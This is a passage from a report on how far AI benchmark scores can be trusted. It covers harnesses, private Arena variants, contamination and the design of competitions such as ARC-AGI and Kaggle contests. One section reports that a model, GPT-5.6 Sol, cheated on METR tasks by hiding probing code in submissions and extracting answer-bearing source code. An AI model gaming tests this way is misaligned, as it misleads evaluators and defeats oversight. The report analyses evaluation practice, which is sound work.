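Private reasoning and compaction are general features. At the other extreme, the makers of ARC-AGI-3 have released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying the moves of human players. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it to show why the official leaderboard never includes scores on the public games. Most harnesses fall between these extremes, and it is hard to tell how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the person who wrote the harness.

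Researchers from Duke University worked with ARC Prize and built a harness around three public games. The harness let a model write Python code to search its own history of actions. ARC Prize then tried it on other public games that the researchers hadn't had access to. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% both times.

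The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the 97.1% as the result on a known game and the 0% as the result on an unfamiliar one. The ARC Prize Foundation also concludes that gains from such harnesses don't carry over from games their builders have seen to ones they haven't. But neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games the foundation lists as the researchers' targets. If both were new to the researchers, the harness worked very well on one unfamiliar game and not at all on the other. The result does show that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and play TR87 once it had a better way of using its history, so its 0% without the harness understated what it could do.

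The same researchers later built a simpler harness, described in *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The software writes every action and grid to a text file, and the model searches the file with code. Adding the file to an ordinary coding agent raised scores on the public games by an average of 18 percentage points. Opus 4.6 reached 42.4% on these games, compared with an official score of 0.5% on the hidden games without tools. Part of that gap is because the public games are easier, and the researchers could also study them in advance.

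They also tested the harness on NetHack, an old dungeon game with quite different rules, where the agent scored up to 2.2 times as high as it did without the file. This is some evidence that the harness does more than prepare an agent for a single test. ARC Prize has since run Astra in the harness, and the model wrote its own maze solver and combat planner. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of a model and its tools, because the human testers could not run code.

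Chollet argues that a truly general system shouldn't need a custom harness, because ordinary people can play the games without help. On the forum LessWrong, momom2 objects that harnesses are the obvious next step for this kind of problem and that ARC Prize shouldn't refuse them all.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as part of the model. A company's servers may give a model tools that testers can't see, and the official rules of ARC-AGI-3 allow this, excluding only the harnesses that testers could add themselves. The ARC Prize Foundation also expects the best ideas from outside harnesses to move into the models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting existing models and was later trained into o1 by OpenAI. So a score that ARC Prize would count as a harness result one year may count as an ordinary model result the next.

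### Attempts and spending

Fox and colleagues' highest score, 97.4% with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, is the better of two runs. Suppose a model wins each game half the time. A tester who gives it one attempt at each game will report about 50%. If she keeps the better of two attempts at each game, she will report about 75%, and if she keeps the best of four, about 94%. All three figures are correct, but the last two apply to a user who can try repeatedly and recognise success.

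Small changes to the scoring rules also affect the score. Symbolica AI's harness for ARC-AGI-3 had a published score of 36.1%. When Fox and colleagues rescored the same recorded games with a newer version of the benchmark's scoring program, the score rose to 39.0%.

Spending more can also raise a score, though not reliably. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes a test of OpenAI's o3 on 100 hidden puzzles from the first ARC-AGI benchmark. According to Chollet's summary, which Willison (2024) quotes, o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 computing budget and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where teams report their own results, one entry on the ARC-AGI-3 public games cost $5,300 and scored 12.3%, while another cost $1,406 and scored 43.9%. Astra's cost in the Standard harness fell as its effort rose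 from medium to maximum, perhaps because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer turns. Readers need to know what a score cost, but there is no simple way to adjust the score for it.

### When the model cheats

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

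The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats those runs:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR has so few very long tasks that excluding the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of them.

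None of the three treatments shows what the model could have done without cheating. It may have cheated because it couldn't solve the task, or because cheating was quicker. METR's usual rule does measure how often the model delivers a legitimate solution, but even that depends on catching the cheating. METR also believes that the prompts in the harness and the wording of the tasks influence how often a model cheats, so another tester with the same tasks could get a different estimate.

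METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. This approach is reasonable, but it means an outside evaluation relied partly on the developer's own measurements.

### Who runs the test

Developers run many of the tests that people quote, and they choose the benchmarks, the settings, and whether to publish. OpenAI's post about ARC-AGI-3 is unusually informative for a developer's report because it explains both settings, gives the score before and after the change, and names the task set. But OpenAI investigated because the official score was surprisingly low, and a company has much less reason to look for a fault in a harness that inflates its model's score. The post ends by recommending OpenAI's own settings to anyone who compares models, which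 makes sense for OpenAI's models but gives testers little guidance on how to treat others.

Contracted evaluators such as METR run their own tests, but they need the developer's cooperation. OpenAI gave METR early access to Sol, including a version without the usual safeguards, and to the model's private reasoning. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR understood that the staff would check only for confidential information, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. However, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. METR tells readers not to regard the evaluation as formal oversight.

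Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute have no models to sell. They too depend largely on developers for access before release.

The organisation that writes a test can also depend on a developer. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved over 25% of Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to most of the solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems said they hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier, and admitted that it should have insisted on more openness. It also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

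Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement, but outsiders had no way to check. Epoch set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, which lets it compare a model's results on problems that OpenAI could and couldn't study. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, which was lower than the score OpenAI had reported. But the public model was not the one that OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed. Because of these differences, comparing the two scores can't show whether access to the problems had helped.

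Epoch's newer collection of unsolved problems, FrontierMath Erdős, avoids part of the dispute because it launched without an answer key that a sponsor could see. For the older problems, readers still need to know which ones OpenAI could study.

### Private trials on Chatbot Arena

Selective reporting is hardest to see when a respected outside site publishes the final score. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by public vote. A user types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with a method much like the one for ranking chess players. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

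$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where *R* is each model's rating. A lead of 100 points means that voters prefer model A 64% of the time, and a lead of 20 points means 53%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. The researchers also collected a random sample of contests between January and March 2025 to find models that companies were testing under anonymous labels. They found 27 variants from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google in the same period, and none from academic laboratories. A company could compare its private scores and release the variant that did best, and the site didn't publish the other scores.

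To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which received 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. In a simulation, the expected rating of a company's best variant rose as the company tested more variants. The paper reports the size of this effect inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

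Arena replied that the two identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so their scores didn't really differ. That is correct, but a company that can discard the lower score still benefits from the chance difference. The margins were roughly 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. The best of 27 identical copies would, on average, score about two standard errors above its true rating, so luck alone would add around 21 points.

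Arena estimates a smaller effect, about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. It also objects that Singh and colleagues arbitrarily chose the spread of abilities in their simulation. Both points are fair. If a model scored well only by luck, its score will drift back down with new votes.

A company that enters the variant voters like best keeps its advantage when fresh votes come in, because voters will go on liking that variant. Arena sees this kind of selection as a benefit, since it helps companies find their best model. But the model Arena's voters like best isn't necessarily the most capable one. For example, according to an Arena statement reproduced in Willison (2025), Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to appeal to human voters, and Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the publicly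 released version as a separate entry.

Singh and colleagues also found large differences in access to the site's data, which companies can use to learn what its voters ask and prefer. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models whose parameters anyone can download together received 29.7%. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters.

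The two sides disagree about whether the access was unfair. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they disclose this. Arena says its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and any provider could test models under them, and notes that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. Rules that apply to everyone can still give some companies an advantage if only those companies know about them or can afford to prepare dozens of variants.

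Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Arena's first reply, by his account, did not address the unpublished scores. Those scores would have been useful in themselves, because a company whose 27 variants score very differently is less dependable than one whose variants all do well.

Arena has since tightened some rules. Under its 2026 policy, a company that wants a score published at launch must confirm in writing that the model it tested is the one it will release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* explains that scores from private testing stay preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Companies may still test several variants in private, and Arena shares those results only with them, although Singh and colleagues' main recommendation was to publish every score.

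Readers can't correct for private trials because they don't know how many there were. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many private trials a company could have run before its published lead would stop being convincing. The number depends on how similar the variants are. Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right, so 27 of them offer fewer chances of a lucky score than 27 unrelated models. Under their assumptions, 27 similar variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones. By the usual 5% standard, a lead of 1.64 standard errors is convincing if the company tested only one model. If it tested 27 similar variants, the lead would have to be about 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors.

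Yang and Chen then checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their scores on fixed benchmarks. In 391 of the pairs, the gap was too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better, even assuming no hidden trials. One of the other three leads would also have stopped being convincing if the company had tested three or more variants and reported only the best.

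### What an independent tester can fix

A tester can be independent in some ways and not in others. METR chose its own tasks and ran them itself, but OpenAI could have blocked some of METR's conclusions. Arena doesn't build models, but it sells evaluations to the laboratories it ranks and earns more when they test more, according to Sacra, an investment research firm. A fully independent tester would set the same rules for every developer, give none of them more access to the test than the others, and publish every result without needing anyone's permission or money.

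A tester with those powers could prevent selective reporting. If Arena had published every private score, Meta could still have entered 27 variants, but readers could have judged the best result alongside the other 26. The tester could also prevent unequal access by giving no company the answers or by giving everyone the same practice material.

An independent tester can still use a poor set-up. ARC Prize had no stake in whether GPT-5.6 Sol did well, and it applied the same harness to every company's models. Yet it published a score of 7.8% for a model that was losing its reasoning after every move. OpenAI, the developer, found the problem; it had an interest in doing so and knew how its models were supposed to work. Testers who keep developers at a distance can lose that knowledge, so it is probably better to let developers propose general settings in public and have the outside tester run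 them, as ARC Prize did for Astra.

Independence also doesn't improve a poor test. momom2 also complains that the human results ARC-AGI-3 uses as a baseline are noisy, a problem that would remain whoever ran the games. The Loebner Prize had outside judges too, and a program that produced nonsense won it two years in a row.

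## How a competition keeps its test unseen

Even a well-run independent test becomes less reliable once the tester publishes its questions or sends them to a company's servers, because later models may have trained on them. Sculley and colleagues conclude that AI researchers should put less weight on fixed benchmarks and more on competitions, which they define as tasks with an objective scoring rule that many independent teams attempt in parallel within a set period.

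### The argument for testing everyone at once

Sculley and colleagues start from the premise that people want a test of a language model to show how it handles kinds of tasks that were not in its training data. A train-test split only shows how the model handles more examples of a familiar kind. They picture a small ring around every training example, and a fair test question has to fall outside all the rings.

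A question that is outside a model's training data today may be in it next month, because a developer can train on it without any outsider knowing. One rule is therefore to treat a test as leaked once anyone shares it online or sends it to a model provider. Under that rule, a published benchmark is leaked on the day it appears. If one model takes the test in March and another takes it in June, the second may have trained on the questions, so the two scores aren't comparable. A competition can avoid this by testing all the systems at the same time, on tasks that are new to every one of them.

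The rule excludes even some careful benchmarks. LiveBench replaces its questions every week, using recent news articles and research papers, and withholds the newest questions. Sculley and colleagues approve of this approach but still see a risk, because the source material was online before the questions were.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) gives some newer support for their distrust of published tests. It reports that contamination worsened sharply within a month and now affects base models. The paper compares each model's ordinary score with its score under "anti-hack" conditions, one of which requires the model to reproduce the question. Under that condition, four base models lost 12 to 15 points on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a word in a sentence refers to. They lost almost nothing on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

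Contamination doesn't fully explain every drop of this kind. The base model of ERNIE-5.5-Flash fell from 98.6% to 11.0% on OpenBookQA, whose questions have four options. Random guessing would score 25%, so losing memorised answers can't explain the whole fall. The model may have handled the new format badly.

### What the argument costs, and whether it holds

Keeping the tasks secret makes a competition's results harder to reproduce. Anyone can download a published benchmark, run a model on it and check the reported score. Outsiders cannot do this while the tasks are secret, and once the organisers release them, a run on a newer model proves little. Sculley and colleagues compare this trade-off to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. They say that, if forced to choose, researchers should give up reproducibility and instead repeat the procedure with new tasks each time. They also argue that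 hundreds of teams attempting one problem at once amount to "a form of real-time reproduction".

Their conclusion that a published benchmark can't be robust to leakage is stronger than their rule supports. Testers use the rule to decide what to assume when they can't check, so it doesn't show that a particular model trained on a particular test, or that the training changed its score much. The rule does support the weaker conclusion that outsiders can't verify a score on a published benchmark, which is a serious problem for anyone who has to rely on one.

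The conflict with reproducibility is also narrower than the comparison with physics implies. A leak affects only models trained or modified afterwards. A model can't have trained on a question written after its parameters were fixed, however many people have read it since. *TML-Bench* (2026) uses this fact to test how well AI agents do data-science work. Its tasks come from Kaggle contests that opened in late October 2025 or later, and it includes only models whose training data ended before the contests began. The software around the agents turns off internet access and scores their answers against hidden labels. Each model gets five runs per setting, and the paper reports the median.

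Other researchers could repeat that test next year with the same models and expect similar results, provided the models were still available and their makers had given the right dates. But they couldn't fairly add a model trained next year, because it might have seen the tasks. Testers can therefore reuse tasks to reproduce results for old models, but they need fresh tasks to compare old and new models fairly. Some benchmarks compromise. Sculley and colleagues mention FACTS Grounding, which publishes half its questions and keeps the rest private. Outsiders can repeat the public half of the test, and a model that does much better on that half than on the private one has probably seen the public questions.

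Competitions have another drawback, which Sculley and colleagues discuss less but which matters more for measuring progress. Each contest ranks only the systems that entered it, on one date. If the winner scores 60% one year and another winner scores 70% the next, AI may have improved, or the second set of tasks may have been easier. Sculley and colleagues recommend treating each result as specific to its date and pooling results in meta-analyses, as medical researchers do. Organisers could separate the two explanations more directly by running last year's winning program, unchanged, on this year's tasks. The comparison would be fair because the program's parameters predate the new tasks.

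### Running the entries offline

Kaggle protects against leaks mainly by running each team's program itself instead of giving out the test. In contests that use this method, a team uploads its program and the parameters of any model it uses. Kaggle copies both to a machine with no network connection, loads the hidden tasks and runs the program for a limited time. The team receives a score but never sees the tasks, and the program can't send them anywhere. The ARC Prize and most of the contests described below work this way.

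Running every entry on the same machines also keeps differences in computing set-up from distorting the comparison. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on a mathematics contest, cites an Anthropic finding that changes to the set-up moved scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at the command line, by about 6 percentage points. If two developers each tested their own model on their own machines, their scores could differ by that much because of the set-up alone.

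An isolated competition measures what teams can do with open models on the hardware provided. It can't measure how good the best models are, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't hand over the parameters of their leading models, so those models can't take part.

Running entries on an offline machine also doesn't correct mistakes in the data. In a Kaggle contest on predicting how long AI programs take to run, the organisers shuffled two groups of data with the same random seed, so entrants could use the order of one group to improve their score on the other. Sculley and colleagues, who describe that case, say each contest has more ways to go wrong than right. They defend competitions on the grounds that thousands of rivals find such faults quickly and discuss them in public. In the year before they wrote, the median featured Kaggle contest had 1,400 forum messages.

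### Writing new problems: the AI Mathematical Olympiad

Test questions need to be new as well as isolated. If organisers took problems from past mathematics exams, the entrants' models would probably have trained on them already. The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) prizes therefore use problems that an international team of mathematicians writes for each contest. The trading firm XTX Markets pays for the prizes from a $10 million fund. The fund's goal is a publicly shared model that can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world contest for school students, according to PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024).

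Kaggle has hosted three main rounds, each with 50 problems in the final test:

| Round opened | Level of the problems | Top score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Intermediate school contests | 29 of 50 (final) |
| October 2024 | National olympiads | 34 of 50 (final) |
| November 2025 | Up to the IMO | At least 44 of 50 (public board) |

Every answer is a whole number, so a program can mark the entries. The team Numina won the first round, and a team from NVIDIA won the second against more than 2,200 others. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* describes how it won. Entries had five hours to complete the test on a small cluster of Kaggle's processors. NVIDIA's researchers trained an open 14-billion-parameter model on millions of worked solutions, most of them written by two larger models. Those solutions could not have included the hidden problems, but they gave the model a lot of practice at similar ones.

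In the third round, entrants could use much larger open models. Deleted User 968128 (2025) noted in *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*, a post on a forum for mathematicians, that the leading entry had reached 38 by December 1, within two weeks of the start. The post lists prizes of about $270,000 for first place and almost $1.6 million for a score of 47. *Model Capability Dominates* links to a notebook, open to all entrants, with a score of 44 in its title. That score comes from the leaderboard entrants could see during the contest, and the final ranking used other problems.

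Scores rose while the problems became harder, so it is fairly safe to conclude that open systems improved. The table can't show by how much, because the problems, the hardware and the permitted models all changed. Each score is also imprecise because there were only 50 problems. The Wilson interval for 34 out of 50 runs from 54% to 79%.

The organisers have also compared open systems with a closed one. In September 2025 they reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3, given a large amount of computing power, had solved 47 of the 50 problems on the second round's public board. By Sculley and colleagues' rule, those problems leaked the moment OpenAI's model received them. The result is still valid because o3 had finished training before it received the problems, but the leak is a reason not to use them on OpenAI's next model. A tester can therefore compare closed models fairly by sending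 them all the new tasks on the same day, without access to their parameters.

Contests for people also provide new problems every year. NVIDIA's Nemotron system officially entered the IMO in July 2026, when its six problems were new to everyone. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that official graders gave the system's proofs 30 points out of 42, one more than a gold medal required. The system received full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Its own checking software had put the total at about 32. That error was larger than the one-point margin for gold, so the result needed outside grading to be credible.

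At the International Olympiad in Informatics, the equivalent contest in programming, a system called Ultra-CC attempted the 2026 problems live, under the same time limits and internet restrictions as the students. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that it scored 535.4, while the best student scored 498.3 and a gold medal required about 361. The developers later ran a more general version of the system five times on the same problems. Its scores averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so every run would have earned gold, but the worst would have finished just behind the best student. A live contest gives a system only one attempt, and reruns like these recover some of the reproducibility that Sculley and colleagues were willing to give up.

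Even when a problem is new, a system can also reach the right whole-number answer by guessing or by faulty reasoning. In June 2026, AIMO Prize (2026) announced a smaller contest with six IMO-style problems, in which experts mark complete proofs. Entrants may use only models from the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus families, whose developers publish the training data as well as the parameters. Anyone who doubts that a problem was new can search that data for it.

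Closed models did worse that month on First Proof, another set of previously unseen problems. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best model scored 6 out of 10, below the standard of top mathematicians. OpenAI released its hundreds of proofs four months later, so the score is weak evidence about the systems available by autumn.

### Answers that nobody has yet

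Someone who writes a problem knows the answer and could give it away. The CAFA 5 protein contest avoided this risk because nobody knew the answers when entries closed. Biologists can read a protein's sequence, its chain of building blocks, much faster than they can find out what it does in a cell, so the functions of many sequenced proteins are unknown.

The organisers asked entrants to predict the functions of such proteins. After the deadline they waited several months while laboratories around the world published new findings, then scored the predictions on the proteins whose functions those findings had revealed. Nearly 2,000 people in 1,625 teams took part. Sculley and colleagues call the design "reasonably leak-proof", and a model seems unlikely to have trained on the answers, though a laboratory might have known an unpublished result.

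With this design, the organizers can't control which proteins are scored. Biologists decide which proteins to study, often because they matter in a disease or resemble ones already understood, so the scored proteins aren't a random sample of the unknown ones. A correct prediction can also count as wrong if nobody has run the experiment that would confirm it. Both problems distort the scores, but they distort the ranking less because they affect all the teams in much the same way.

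OpenVaccine, another biology contest on Kaggle, shows that contest predictions can hold up in the laboratory. Entrants predicted how fast messenger RNA, the active ingredient of some vaccines, breaks down. The entrants improved on the best existing method by 25% in four weeks, according to Sculley and colleagues. The organisers then confirmed that the winning programs also worked on RNA sequences much longer than those in the contest.

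A competition can use questions whose answers are still unknown only if those answers will soon emerge, as they do for protein structures, elections and prices. This method doesn't suit a test of planning or social understanding, because someone has to write both the task and the marking scheme.

### Collecting the test after the deadline: the Konwinski Prize

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, wanted a version of SWE-bench that nobody could have trained on. SWE-bench takes its programming tasks from GitHub, a site where developers store code and report faults in it. Both the benchmark and the code are public, and Konwinski (2024) wrote in *konwinski prize* that he had always wondered how the ranking would change if the test were private. He offered $1 million to the first open system to score above 90% on a test made of faults reported only after the entries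 were in. He limited the prize money to open models to encourage independent developers to enter, according to Semafor's *databricks co founder offers 1 million prize to solve ai coding problems*.

Entries closed in March 2025. *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (Konwinski, 2025) reports 616 teams. Kaggle froze their programs for about three months while the organisers collected new fault reports and the developers' repairs. The frozen programs then tried to fix the same faults offline.

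The winner, Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, scored 7.5%. When the organisers announced this in July 2025, the best systems were scoring about 75% on SWE-bench Verified, the version that engineers had checked.

Much of the tenfold difference has causes other than contamination. The 75% came from large closed models, while the winning entry used an open model with 32 billion parameters. A fairer comparison is SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open model of the same size, which solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified according to Princeton RSE's *NeurIPS spotlight*. Some of the remaining 33-point gap may come from the contest's limits on time and hardware. The tasks also differed, because engineers had removed many unfair ones from SWE-bench Verified, whereas Konwinski's team adapted the automatic process that had collected the original, unchecked set.

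Rerunning the winning program on old SWE-bench tasks, under contest conditions, would narrow down the possible causes. If it scored about 10%, contamination would explain very little. If it scored 40%, the cause would have to be contamination or harder tasks, not the limits on time and hardware. Without that run, the result shows that SWE-bench scores were a poor guide to how a small open model would do on new bugs under tight limits, but not why.

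The target of 90% may also have been unreachable. OpenAI's later audit found serious faults in 16% of SWE-bench Verified, even though three engineers had checked every candidate task. A set collected automatically is unlikely to have fewer faults. If the tests for one task in six rejected correct repairs, a perfect programmer would score about 83% and miss the prize.

Konwinski wrote in 2025 that his team was already working on the next phase, but no results from a later round appear to have been published. The design is hard to repeat because each round needs a new set of tasks and months of waiting, and the models are out of date by the time the scores arrive. If time horizons double every four months, as Anthropic estimates, a three-month freeze leaves the models most of a doubling behind.

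The same design is easier to run when new material arrives constantly. Arena and Kaggle held a contest in 2024 and 2025 to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. The organisers scored the entries on conversations that users had after the deadline.

### Why there is a second hidden set

Contests that run for months usually have a public leaderboard so that teams can see whether their ideas work. Each score reveals a little about the hidden test. If the test consisted of yes-or-no questions, a team could change one answer at a time and see whether its score rose or fell. It would have the whole answer key after as many submissions as there are questions. Contests therefore limit submissions, but a team can still learn a lot from a few carefully chosen ones.

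Towards Data Science's *How to LB probe on Kaggle* describes how four submissions, none of them a real attempt at prediction, helped reveal what was in the public test of a contest on predicting laboratory earthquakes. For each stretch of data, entrants had to estimate how many seconds remained until the next quake, and the score was the average error. Submitting zero for every answer gave a score of 4.017, which must therefore be the average of the hidden answers. Submitting 10 for every answer gave 5.982. The two scores add up to almost exactly 10, which happens only if practically no answer is above 10. Two more submissions, at 4.5 and 9.72, and the length of the test data, which a published article had disclosed, were enough to infer that the public test covered one stretch starting 9.72 seconds before a quake and another starting 4.5 seconds before one.

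Luck distorts a leaderboard even if nobody probes it. Suppose 1,000 teams enter programs that are equally good, each able to solve 30% of all tasks of a certain kind, and the public test has 120 tasks. If their errors are independent, the programs' scores will scatter around 30% with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{120}} \approx 4.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

The best of 1,000 independent draws is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the leader would score about 44%, 14 points above any program's true score.

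For this reason, organisers keep a second hidden set and use it only after the deadline. In ARC Prize 2025, Chollet and colleagues used ARC-AGI-2's fully private set only once, to determine the prizes. In the earlier example, the team that led with 44% should expect about 30% on the new tasks, because anything it had gained on the public set by probing or luck wouldn't help there.

But the second set doesn't remove luck from the winning score. If the organisers rank all 1,000 programs on another 120 tasks, some program, though probably a different one, will again score near 44%, and that score will be just as inflated. To learn how good the winner really is, the organisers would have to test it again on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

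Real contests are less extreme than this. Some teams are better than others, so part of the winner's lead usually comes from skill. Teams also copy one another's public code and build on the same few models, so their errors overlap. If 1,000 entries varied only as much as 10 independent ones, luck would add about 6 points to the leader's score. Test size matters even more. With 12,000 tasks instead of 120, luck would add only about 1.4 points, even with 1,000 independent entries.

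Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public and final results across more than a hundred Kaggle contests and found little overfitting, even though thousands of teams had tuned their programs against some of the public leaderboards. Sculley and colleagues were surprised by this and report that a program's place on the public leaderboard was a remarkably good indicator of its place on the private one.

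The finding suggests that repeated scoring on a hidden test does less damage than it could in theory, so a tester can probably show entrants their scores without ruining the test. But the contests it covers predate today's language models, and many had thousands of test examples, which leave little room for luck. The finding is less reassuring for contests with 50 mathematics problems or 120 puzzles, where a few lucky answers can decide who wins.

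## The ARC Prize, 2020 to 2026

The ARC-AGI benchmarks have had a public contest every year since 2020 except 2021, the longest record of any current contest aimed at general ability. The best program in the first contest solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles. By September 2026, a frontier model had won almost every game in the third version of the benchmark. Frontier models can't enter the contests, but the ARC Prize Foundation tests them separately on the same benchmarks, so their scores can be compared with those of small open systems.

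### Two kinds of puzzle and a set of games

Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each puzzle has two or more example pairs of grids, typically three, and at least one test grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives examples of the hidden rules that turn the first grid of a pair into the second, such as moving objects as if gravity pulled them, or removing everything but the largest shape. In a gravity puzzle, the first grid of each pair might contain scattered blocks, and the second the same blocks resting on the bottom edge. The test-taker then has two attempts to draw the finished version of a new grid of scattered blocks.

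The puzzles are meant to isolate the ability to work out an unfamiliar rule from very little evidence. Every puzzle has its own rule, so a memorised answer is useless, and three examples are too few for ordinary statistical learning. The puzzles should require only core knowledge, such as how objects behave and how to count. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the official list of core knowledge is incomplete, because several puzzles also depend on the logical operations AND, OR and NOT.

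ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but needs longer chains of reasoning. According to Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, the benchmark's designers removed puzzles that a computer could solve by brute force, and most of the new ones combine at least two rules. In an invented example, the test-taker might have to delete all but the largest shape and then slide it to the edge indicated by the colour of a corner cell. Each step is easy, but the test-taker has to discover both rules and the meaning of the corner cell from the same few examples.

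ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with turn-based games that come without instructions. In one game, tu93, the player moves through a maze containing guards and moving patrols. Each game uses at most five keys, an undo button and a click on a chosen cell.

*ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's paper on the benchmark, lists four abilities the games are meant to test: exploring, working out how the game behaves, identifying the goal, and planning. The older puzzles mainly tested the second, because test-takers received all the information at once and always had to produce the missing grid.

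The designers also tried to make every game different. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They had software play at random for up to a million steps, and rejected levels that random play would win more than once in 10,000 tries. They exempted opening levels, which serve as a tutorial. In one game, random play wins the first level once in 355 tries.

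Each version has public tasks for practice and hidden tasks for scoring. eWeek reports that ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 training puzzles, plus 120 puzzles in each of its public, semi-private and fully private test sets. Chollet and colleagues report only 400 training puzzles, but eWeek's figure fits better with the foundation's statement that public puzzles outnumbered private ones by about ten to one.

ARC-AGI-3 reverses that balance, with 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for the contest. The public games are also easier, and their mechanics overlap little with those of the hidden games. The foundation made these changes because it suspected that models had been trained too much on the older puzzles. Gemini 3's use of the ARC-AGI colour code suggested this.

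### How the foundation tested people

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the tasks in its benchmarks. This means that some people solved each task, not that a typical person could solve them all. The two people who tried the original hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. Between them they solved every puzzle, but two people are too few to represent the public.

For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested more than 400 members of the public. It tested them in person in San Diego, on rented computers, to keep the puzzles from leaking, according to AI Engineer's notes on a talk by Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president. Between 2 and 10 people attempted each puzzle, and the foundation kept only puzzles that at least two people solved. The average score was 60%. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, ten times as long as for ARC-AGI-1.

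For ARC-AGI-3, 486 people tried 414 candidate games in 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. The foundation says that ten people attempted each game, although its total of 2,893 attempts works out at about seven per game. The total may be incomplete, since the foundation excluded careless sessions and attempts of 30 actions or fewer. A game qualified if at least two people completed every level the first time they saw it.

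This isn't a demanding requirement. Suppose only one person in five can complete a particular game. The chance that at least two of ten testers complete it is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} - 10 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^{9} \approx 62\%$$

so most games of that difficulty would qualify. Many of the actual games were easier, since six or more people completed them.

The testers may also have been able to do better than they did. They received $115 to $140 for taking part and only $5 for each game they completed. Half of the unsuccessful attempts ended within 5.9 minutes, long before the 20-minute limit, which suggests that many testers gave up.

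### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a score

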